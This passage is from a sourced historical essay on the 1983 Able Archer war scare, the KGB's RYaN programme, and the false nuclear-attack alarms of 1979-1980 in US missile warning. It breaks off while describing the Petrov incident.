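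Miles is less convincing on the telegram. No copy has turned up, and KGB officers who served in Washington did not remember it. But Gordievsky said it went to stations in Western Europe, so officers in Washington may never have received it. Miles prefers the explanation that KGB agents passed on rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky misread them. That is possible, but no document supports it either.

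### The replies

Some replies to this argument predate Miles's article. The National Security Archive (2013) pointed out that Soviet analysts knew the exercise by the name of the whole series, Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior figure on the General Staff, did not remember "Able Archer" but named Autumn Forge among the most dangerous exercises. A Soviet official who did not recognise the name "Able Archer" may therefore still have been alarmed at the time. This does not account for the officers who recognised the name and called the exercise ordinary.

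In 2018 the National Security Archive published more evidence from the Soviet side. In February 1984 the General Staff's confidential journal, *Military Thought*, reviewed NATO's 1983 exercises and concluded that they had been difficult to distinguish from preparation for a large attack. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff was following the exercise constantly. The Archive conceded that it had no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

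Miles also cites Yesin, who said that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and did not expect a nuclear strike. The two statements are compatible, because a commander can think an attack very unlikely and still load the aircraft if being wrong would be disastrous.

More American records came out in February 2021, after Miles's article had appeared. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reported that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had stood on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs on board, and that the alert had included preparations for using them immediately. These details make it harder to treat the Soviet response as routine. Miles had read it partly as a signal to Washington that Soviet forces were ready. But the Advisory Board noted that commanders ordered many of the steps to be hidden from American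 intelligence, which makes little sense if they were meant as a signal. The Board also dated the return to normal to 11 November, the last day of the exercise, and on that timing the alert did cover the nuclear phase.

A month after the release, Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, held to his view. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, supported him and warned against inferring what Soviet leaders thought from American archives. That caution applies to the new records because intercepted signals can show that crews loaded bombs, but not what anyone in the Kremlin believed.

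Britain's own assessment might help answer the question. Ministry of Defence papers quoted in the National Security Archive's *British Documents Confirm UK Alerted US to Danger of Able Archer 83* (2013) describe an "unprecedented Soviet reaction", which led ministers to consider how to raise it with Washington. The main British intelligence report was still secret when Miles wrote. In *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), an exchange with a sceptic, Jones suggested that this report and the passages still missing from the American review might show that the danger was even greater. According to Miles, Gordon Barrass, who served on the committee that wrote the British report, remembers it as more reassuring than the American one.

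### Which claims survive

The evidence does not support the claim that the world came within a step of nuclear war that November. No document shows Soviet leaders considering a pre-emptive strike, and the Politburo's agenda is hard to explain if they were. But the Soviet military's response was unusual. During a NATO exercise, parts of the Soviet air force prepared nuclear weapons for use, largely in secret, and senior officers said afterwards that they had trouble telling such exercises from a real attack.

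Miles is right that the shared warning system, with its agreed catalogue and computer analysis, was unfinished in 1983. But the loop required only a standing order to report, officers willing to fill in the reports, and a headquarters inclined to believe them, and all three were in place by that summer. Miles's East German evidence also reveals little about the KGB's own VRYAN model, which was reportedly already in service.

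RYaN certainly repeated Soviet leaders' fears, and it probably hardened them within the KGB's leadership, where Kryuchkov told his officers in early 1984 that the danger of nuclear war had reached "dangerous proportions". There is no good evidence that it changed the Politburo's mind. It may even have calmed people in the end. The Advisory Board presumed that years of searching had produced no concrete sign of an attack, and listed this among the possible reasons the mood in Moscow improved in late 1984.

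### Doubts inside, and a long afterlife

In talks with the East Germans in August 1984, Lev Shapkin of the KGB called for better indicators and said that "clear-headedness" about the whole programme was mandatory. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign espionage, added a note of his concerns to the record of the talks. He wanted constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis and stressed the need to know the actual situation. Jones, writing in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, infers that both men worried that false warnings might provoke a Soviet pre-emptive strike. There is no mention in the record of any mistake during Able Archer.

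Wolf had recognised that RYaN lacked someone whose job was to judge the whole situation and who did not depend on finding more indicators. His superiors chose to expand the programme. The KGB had created its new RYaN division that July and was struggling to find qualified people for it. In February 1985, Mielke ordered the entire Stasi to make the search for signs of an attack its absolute priority. Wolf organised the work as instructed, though he later called it a burdensome waste of time.

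Belief in the threat was fading at the same time. According to the Advisory Board, KGB officers in London sensed by mid-1984 that Moscow's instructions were becoming a ritual. When London's acting station chief raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied only with a swear word. Fischer objects that Gordievsky, the source for much of this, no longer saw the cable traffic and missed the expansion. Both accounts may be right, because an organisation can hire people for a task its senior officers have stopped taking seriously.

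The monthly reports continued until at least April 1989. One from September 1987 covered the planned elimination of NATO missiles, though its title referred to signs of a sudden nuclear attack. RYaN still ranked third among the KGB's foreign intelligence priorities in the summer of 1989 and did not end until late 1991. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, said RYaN produced regular statements that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

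RYaN reports kept arriving while Gorbachev was negotiating away whole classes of missiles, so they did not stop a leader who saw things differently from acting on his own views. Schaefer suggests the programme may even have helped disarmament, by adding to the anxieties that pushed Moscow towards it.

### Washington's opposite mistake

In March 1984 President Reagan prepared to ask his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether "all the huffing and puffing" was propaganda. The National Security Archive, which published the index card with his question, found no record of the answer but thinks it should have been "both".

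His intelligence agencies gave a firmer answer. In a special estimate that May, they said that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they repeated this in almost the same words in August. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the May estimate, thought the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". The agencies explained each unusual Soviet action by a separate military or political purpose, so they did not see a pattern in them.

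The Advisory Board, which reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 people, found this confidence unjustified. The analysts had admitted knowing too little about the Soviet leaders' state of mind and how Moscow had interpreted NATO's exercises. Deep in the text they conceded that the Soviet worry might be real, but they left this out of the headline judgement.

The analysts reasoned that Moscow could not have expected an attack during Able Archer because only selected air units had raised their readiness. This reasoning was flawed because they never set out what a frightened but cautious Soviet Union would have done differently. Some intelligence officials later told the Advisory Board that Moscow may have been getting ready quietly so as not to make matters worse. The analysts also seem to have assumed that units they knew nothing about had stayed at normal readiness.

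In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum with a different reading, based on the work of the agencies' warning staff. Casey stressed that many of the Soviet measures were expensive. For example, the army had stopped lending its trucks and soldiers for the harvest, a step it had last taken before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. A government that only wanted to make an impression abroad could have done so more cheaply. The memorandum surprised Reagan, but Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, still doubted that the Soviets could fear an American first strike, since he knew how preposterous the idea was. Intelligence officers call this mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary sees the world as you do.

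The warning specialists also had less standing than the experts on the Soviet Union, and they usually lost such disputes. While people in Moscow had an incentive to find danger, the agencies in Washington were under pressure to agree on one clear answer, and they were slow to give it up once they had put it in writing. When they accepted in 1988 that the fear had been real, they said so in a tightly restricted annex that few policymakers would see.

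If Miles is right, the 1984 estimates reached roughly the correct conclusion, but the analysts' method was still unsound. The Advisory Board described its criticism as mainly procedural, and the evidence was too poor to justify a confident statement about what Soviet leaders believed.

### The Perroots decision

During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert level. He advised against raising the American alert level in response, and it stayed the same.

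Matching the alert would have been an ordinary precaution, but it would also have given Soviet observers a real American alert to report in the same week that Moscow was telling its stations about one that had not happened. When the National Security Archive published Perroots's account, it noted that the CIA had later acknowledged the possibility of "serious escalatory consequences".

The Advisory Board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack under cover of an exercise. The halt in Soviet flights had lasted nearly a week before the Americans noticed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany, and news of some other units arrived about two weeks after the exercise had ended. Perroots made the right choice with little of the relevant information, and another officer with the same reports could reasonably have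 chosen the opposite.

Miles credits the White House with one deliberate precaution, keeping Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise so that it would look like a rehearsal. His source is an interview McFarlane gave in October 1989, but McFarlane told the Advisory Board that he could not remember hearing anything about the exercise. An American official's memory was this uncertain after six years, so Soviet generals' recollections after a quarter of a century deserve similar caution.

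Perroots was still troubled when he retired in January 1989, and he wrote a letter complaining that the agencies had never dealt with the episode properly. The chairman of the council that produced the national estimates replied that "the failing here was not grave". Perroots's letter led to the Advisory Board's review.

### The Advisory Board's remedy

The Advisory Board wanted estimates on matters of national survival to take a different form, which it called a comparative risk assessment. It did not think a reorganisation would help.

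Analysts would begin by writing out each major interpretation of the evidence in full, without forcing a choice between them. For 1983 there were three:

1. Soviet leaders had not changed their thinking. They were using propaganda and deception to slow the American arms build-up and divide NATO.
2. Factions in the Kremlin were competing for power, or wanted to shift the blame for a poor economy, and so exaggerated the American threat.
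3. Soviet leaders really believed that the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

Next, they would give each interpretation a rough probability, such as "slightly better than even", and then separately estimate how much harm would follow if the United States rejected it and it turned out to be true. The Advisory Board supplied no figures, so the numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method. Harm is scored from 0 to 100.

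| Interpretation | Probability | What happens if Washington wrongly rejects it | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 50% | It makes concessions to a bluff, such as delaying new missiles | 5 | 2.5 |
| Power struggle | 30% | It misjudges who is in charge and may strengthen the hardliners | 10 | 3 |
| Real fear | 20% | It holds provocative exercises and sets off a Soviet alert or worse | 100 | 20 |

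The third interpretation is the least likely, but rejecting it wrongly is by far the most dangerous mistake. That would remain true if analysts cut its probability to 5% and divided the rest between the other two in the same proportion. An estimate limited to the most likely answer would contain only "propaganda" and omit this danger. The Advisory Board thought that someone in 1984 could reasonably have ranked the first or second interpretation as most likely, though it believed that would have been wrong. Even with that ranking, comparing the dangers of rejecting each interpretation would have shown the need for care.

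Washington could have kept its missiles and still warned commanders that their exercises might frighten Moscow, and planners could have dropped the most realistic parts. The Advisory Board also endorsed a recommendation that intelligence estimates should list the future events that should change the odds, so that readers would know when a judgement was out of date.

RYaN illustrates a weakness in this method, which will rank any scenario first if its potential harm is great enough, however improbable it is. A KGB analyst could have used the same reasoning to justify treating every blood drive as a sign of war. The remedy is to compare the harm that each possible error would cause. If Washington wrongly believed that the Soviets were afraid, the result was some unnecessary restraint. But a false belief in an American attack could lead Moscow to launch a nuclear war by mistake. Dismissing a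 real attack would also have been catastrophic, so the harm from one error could not settle what Moscow should do. The Soviet analyst would have had to ask how likely an attack was, and which precautions would be safe if none was coming.

The Advisory Board expected analysts to keep producing single confident answers unless policymakers refused to accept them. It made policymakers responsible for insisting on seeing the alternatives.

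## How did American missile warning raise false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and how were they caught?

The KGB's RYaN programme collected signs that an attack might be coming, and nobody could quickly prove any of them wrong. American missile warning had the narrower job of tactical warning, which a second sensor can check within minutes. Even so, on one day in November 1979 and two days in June 1980, screens in American command posts falsely showed a large Soviet attack.

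Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the system worked.

### Sensors and command posts

Infrared satellites detected a launch first, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The Pave Paws radars on the American coasts would find missiles fired from submarines within minutes, and a chain of older radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, would find land-based missiles several minutes later.

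Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors using different physical effects, here heat and radar reflection, should both confirm a launch. The rule helps because a single harmless cause is unlikely to trigger both. Some things in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce an infrared signal like a rocket motor's, but they don't include a solid object that radar can track.

Four command posts received the results. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed the results to the other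 three posts. SAC officers could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD.

### Three levels of conference

If the data looked threatening or odd, the duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference* by telephone. It ended when the commander of NORAD judged whether there was a threat to North America. If there might be one, more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a *threat assessment conference*, and steps began to help the forces survive an attack. The President would join for a *missile attack conference*.

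| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. Hart and Goldwater do not explain the increase. Each conference followed either a real physical event detected by a sensor or a change in how the sensors were set up. The designers had set a low threshold to avoid missing a launch.

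Possible threats came up once or twice a week in 1979 and more often in 1980, and none was an attack. An alarm at the lowest level was therefore very weak evidence of an attack. The crews got a lot of practice at sorting harmless signals from worrying ones, but they also had every reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

The conferences were designed mainly for cases where a sensor had detected something, but the computers and communication lines could also produce false data without any outside trigger. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that this happened perhaps two or three times a year. That was an estimate, because nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

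### Real objects, misjudged

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on both calls.

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The rules called for a more urgent conference, which would have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The Pentagon's duty officer considered calling one but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted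 time of impact was passing.

NORAD's "high confidence" may have been justified if it referred to the equipment. Odom mentioned another radar that had reported a track with high confidence a few weeks earlier. That report was accurate, but the object was again space debris. A sensor can work perfectly and still detect something other than a missile, so a listener who hears "high confidence" needs to know whether it refers to the sensor or to the attack.

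The second case occurred on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time (15 March in Greenwich). A Soviet submarine force near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, fired four missiles during training. Such launches were not unusual, but early in a missile's flight the computers can only calculate a range of places where it might land, called a threat fan. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes later the trackers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

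Dual phenomenology could not have resolved that alarm, because the missiles were real and infrared and radar would have agreed. The only way to find out where they were going was to keep watching. Without waiting for the answer, SAC changed the readiness of its forces two minutes before the conference began, and an airborne command post started to roll as the conference opened.

The order in which sensors reported was sometimes a better clue than how many reported. In June 1978 a radar near the end of the warning sequence reported an attack that the earlier sensors should already have seen. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that this made an attack very unlikely from the start. NORAD found a computer mistake within seven minutes.

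### 9 November 1979

In November 1979, NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. On November 9, the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. The data flowed into the operational system for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what followed in a memorandum to President Carter, and *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) recommended passing it on to him. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The staff at NORAD could not tell at once that it was false, understandably, since the scenario's writers had meant it to look like a mass attack. They began the procedures for alerting forces and checking the data. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment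 conference.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong, because they received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected nothing. The satellites were also working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that the conference had conclusively dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm.

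By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, had taken off without the President or the defence secretary on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, however, reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the commanders, but he was also defending the system to the President.

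Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the fault and failed. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, could not tell whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both", according to a letter published by the Archive. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but was turned down for lack of money.

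Brown had assured Carter in November 1979 that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody would again connect a test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real data twice, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the first case, a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as a real one. In the second, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position.

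No forces reacted either time. For the second test, all the users had received 72 hours' notice and were connected by telephone, and warning lights at NORAD showed that a test was under way. The new procedures had not kept test data out, although Brown had promised they would, but they let people recognise the data immediately.

### Six minutes or eight?

A later posting by the National Security Archive seems to contradict Brown. According to its headline, NORAD concluded on 9 November that an "attack was underway", eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. If so, the President received a seriously misleading account, because NORAD would have declared a real attack at least two minutes after everyone, according to Brown, had dismissed the warning.

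The Air Force Historical Foundation also gives eight minutes, but as the time NORAD took to declare its confidence that *no* attack was under way. This version fits the other evidence much better. The State Department's cable to the NATO allies, *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), states that all commands had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. That December, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start. Nobody called a missile attack conference, which would have been the next step if NORAD had concluded that missiles were coming.

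Even the more reassuring reading leaves a gap between six minutes and eight. The conference may have reached its view before NORAD issued a formal assessment. Two minutes is a long time when a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than ten.

### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about the November alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report about 250 incoming Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

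The Archive accepted this account in 2012, but parts of it don't fit the 9 November alarm well. A press report from the time, summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), dated the alarm to "yesterday morning", which would be an unusual way to describe 3 a.m. Officials also told the reporter that the warning had not been urgent enough to justify notifying top leaders, though they may have wanted to avoid frightening the public. The account also includes three calls with waits between them, which is hard to reconcile with an alarm that duty officers began to doubt within a minute.

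There were night calls on other dates. Odom was on a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October, but nobody connected Brzezinski to it. Odom was on another in the early hours of 3 June 1980, which he described as "eerie". The false numbers that night consisted of zeros and twos, like the 2,200 in Gates's story. Brzezinski may well have received a terrifying call and later attached it to the wrong alarm, or Gates may have combined two alarms. Either way, the story is weak evidence of how close Carter came to a decision in November.

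### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller had the alert crews board their bombers and tankers and start the engines.

The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Soon afterward, SAC's screen showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screen showed submarine missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference, and the four posts tried to work out where the data were coming from.

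The fault was in a chip in the multiplexer, the device that assembled NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD transmitted constantly to check that its lines were open. When nothing was happening, it sent a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had begun to fail and was replacing some of the zeros with twos. The characters 0 and 2 differ by a single binary digit in standard computer codes, so one wrong bit was enough to change one into the other. A "000" could become "002" or "200", and the recipient would see a correctly formatted report of an attack.

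The errors were random and differed between recipients. They arose after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis, and NORAD had no way of seeing what it was sending, so its own screens stayed blank while its equipment sent reports of hundreds of missiles to everyone else.

The officers decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give their three reasons:

1. The sensors had not detected any missiles.
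2. The display did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce.
3. The command posts were receiving different numbers.

The second and third clues depended on the fault being erratic. A fault that sent every post the same plausible number would have removed the third clue, and one that made the number rise steadily might have removed the second. The November test scenario came close to this kind of fault because it showed a coherent attack. Only the first clue, that the sensors had detected nothing, was decisive in both cases, and it was available because some sensor data bypassed NORAD's computers. If all the data had come through NORAD, the other posts would have had to rely on NORAD's word over the telephone.

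PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four major false alarms, three of which were similarly resolved when satellites showed no attack. In the fourth, a Soviet case, a satellite caused the error.

### A conference that launched an aircraft

Although nobody believed the data, the Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, left the ground after the commander of NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The President's own command aircraft taxied into position near Washington but did not take off.

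The conferences moved slowly. According to a timeline in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), the threat assessment conference began 12 minutes after the display conference and lasted six minutes. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (1980), Bartholomew told the Secretary of State that each of the June alarms had lasted about three minutes. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), written for the President, gives about 30 minutes for the first. Three minutes seems to be the time it took to recognise the error, and 30 minutes the time it took to stop reacting to it.

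NORAD's engineers restored the computer configuration of 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and false reports of land-based missiles reached SAC and the Pentagon. Engineers had by then changed the software to detect a repeat of the error, but it did not do so immediately. Some SAC crews started their engines again. This time the officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference, and the President's aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

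Investigators traced both alarms, and a six-second one on 28 May, to the multiplexer, where they suspected a 46-cent chip. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests. Outside laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the explanation, but the chip remained the most likely cause.

### The repairs

Hart and Goldwater single out four changes:

1. New programs followed each message through its preparation, to check that what NORAD sent matched what had gone in.
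2. A new display at NORAD showed its staff what the other posts were receiving.
3. The routine message no longer had spaces for numbers of missiles and reported only on the state of the line. If a message containing missile numbers went out, an alarm sounded at NORAD.
4. SAC's duty officer no longer had to alert the bomber crews at any sign of an attack. Under most conditions he first compared NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

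The third repair, a new message format, was probably the most valuable, because a chip could still fail, but changing one character in a routine message could no longer turn it into a report of an attack. The Pentagon listed "faulty message design" as a cause, alongside the chip.

The fourth changed how quickly people acted on a warning. It made a needless alert less likely, but it could also delay bomber crews in a real attack, when they would have only a few minutes to escape. The commanders evidently decided the comparison was worth the delay.

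NORAD also added a mathematical check. The sender calculates a number from the contents of each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation, so an altered digit produces a mismatch. Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a permanent telephone link between the command posts let officers overrule the computers faster. NORAD finally got its separate test centre, which had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. The GAO (1985), the auditing office of Congress, testified that fixing the chip and the testing problems cost more than $16 million.

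Investigators disagreed about the deeper causes. Hart and Goldwater blamed purchasing rules that made NORAD buy its computers through the same procedures as an office buying payroll machines. The system that failed dated from a 1968 design and had entered service only in 1979. GAO's auditors looked for a link between those rules and the failures and found none. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) traces the false alarms to software design and procedural errors. It attributes the system's wider troubles to divided management, with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, and to an order to use standard military computers that did not suit the job.

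The two inquiries also looked at who should control the system. The senators wanted one commander to manage the warning equipment. They also recommended keeping the people who judge whether the country is under attack separate from the people who would respond. They admitted that this question had received little formal study, but everyone they asked supported the separation. In June, it had allowed SAC to check the alarming display on its screen with another command that had no bombers to protect.

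### Moscow's complaint

On 14 November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret message calling the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. American officials had meant that detail to be reassuring, since it implied that the warning had never been serious, but to Moscow it suggested that officers could put forces on alert without their leaders knowing.

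The Pentagon drafted a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, objected in a memo published by the National Security Archive. He asked whether Washington would not be concerned if it learned that a similar alarm had sent up a dozen Soviet planes. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. He proposed telling the Soviets that their concern was understandable.

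Washington sent a version of the harsher text anyway, because it feared that Moscow would use the incident to influence a NATO decision, due that December, on deploying new missiles in Europe. An official well below cabinet rank delivered the reply on 4 December, and the Soviets answered that they had been expressing a "profound and natural concern". After the June alarms, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised the subject with the American ambassador in Moscow. Edmund Muskie, by then Secretary of State, assured the Soviet ambassador in Washington that human judgement would keep a false signal from starting a war.

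Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert on their screens might order their own alert and start a chain reaction. An official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." The possible Soviet reaction was the least tested part of the American defence of the system. American officers could check their own sensors for Soviet missiles, but they could not check how their precautions looked from Moscow. Starting bomber engines is a sensible way to save the bombers, but it may also look like preparation for a strike.

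### How close was it?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had "in no way" brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war. Bartholomew argued that the computer worked only as a "burglar alarm" and played no direct part in a decision to retaliate. They were right on the narrow question of how close the country came to nuclear war. No one called a missile attack conference. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, and a bomber would have needed many more orders before leaving on a nuclear mission.

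Other official judgements were less reassuring. The auditors wrote in 1981 that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 they told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The senators also wrote that the system as a whole had worked properly, because people had corrected the machine's mistake at every step. Their own account only partly supports this. Before the fourth repair, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of a missile attack. A human gave the order on 3 June, but the instructions left him little to decide. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* said that SAC "responds automatically". Human judgement prevented the later, more dangerous steps, but the first ones went ahead before anyone had finished assessing the warning or, in the case of the Pacific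 aircraft, even after they had finished.

Hart and Goldwater also found "an air of confusion" among the command posts after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. They asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. A false alarm can make a missed attack more likely, because a crew that has just spent 20 minutes proving its screen wrong may be slow to believe the next warning.

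It also helped that the two countries were not in a direct military confrontation on any of these dates, although relations were poor, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the Archive summarises, argues that officials might have been jumpier in a crisis, or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm. The March launch from near the Kurils shows that such a coincidence was possible. If it had happened on 3 June, the satellites would have detected real launches while the faulty chip was generating false ones, and the officers would have lost their strongest reason to doubt the warning.

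The "burglar alarm" argument depended on what the war plan allowed, and in the late 1970s the plan gained an option to launch land-based missiles before an incoming attack could destroy them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for firm confirmation. Odom had objected as early as the autumn of 1979, arguing in a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for such a decision and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Under that option, a false warning could lead within minutes to the launch of missiles that could not be recalled.

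Brown told Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert, and that the country would have to rely on the people who read the data. Blair later wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not set off alerts.

In June, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission, since the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted forces that could survive an attack and respond later, so that a president would not have to decide in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide. By 17 July he had changed his mind about an inquiry, at least one run from the White House. Odom (1980) argued in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* that the matter belonged in the Pentagon, and that a study could start "debates we cannot win" about the weaknesses of the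 command system.

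## When did people rightly doubt a warning system, and when did they misread one?

American officers recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false within minutes. Five other cases suggest when a country can rely on people to do that. In 1960, 1983 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian officers received warnings of a possible nuclear attack and rightly doubted them or waited. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The cruiser's crew misread correct data from the machine, so the lesson is not simply to trust people over machines.

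### The moon over Thule

The United States built a radar at Thule, Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. On 5 October 1960, the radar detected the rising moon and sent NORAD signals that indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015).

A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse it sends. The echo from a missile 3,000 miles away returns in about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. Equipment that matches the late echo to a recent pulse will place the moon within missile range. The 99.9%, like NORAD's "high confidence" in October 1979, may have been a fair measure of whether something was there, but not of what it was.

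Popular retellings of the alarm differ widely. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles on the display and NORAD at its highest alert level, while Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* describes nearly 1,000 missiles. Military Wiki states that the computer never predicted an impact and that the sheer volume of data caused the concern. If Military Wiki is right, the officers had less to overrule than the famous percentage suggests.

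The officers also had two good reasons for doubt. The radar was new, and according to Today I Found Out, it had gone into service that same day. And Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a session of the United Nations, which made a Soviet surprise attack seem unlikely. No radar could have supplied that second reason, and the officers had perhaps 20 minutes to think of it.

### Petrov and the five missiles

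Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. DePastino notes that a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner 25 days earlier, and that relations with Washington were very bad.

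*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a probable explanation. The satellites took turns watching the American missile fields. From about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, the satellite on duty saw Montana at a grazing angle, through a long stretch of air. The designers had chosen this angle because air absorbs infrared light, so the long path would remove most of the sunlight reflected from below and make the hot exhaust of a climbing missile stand out.

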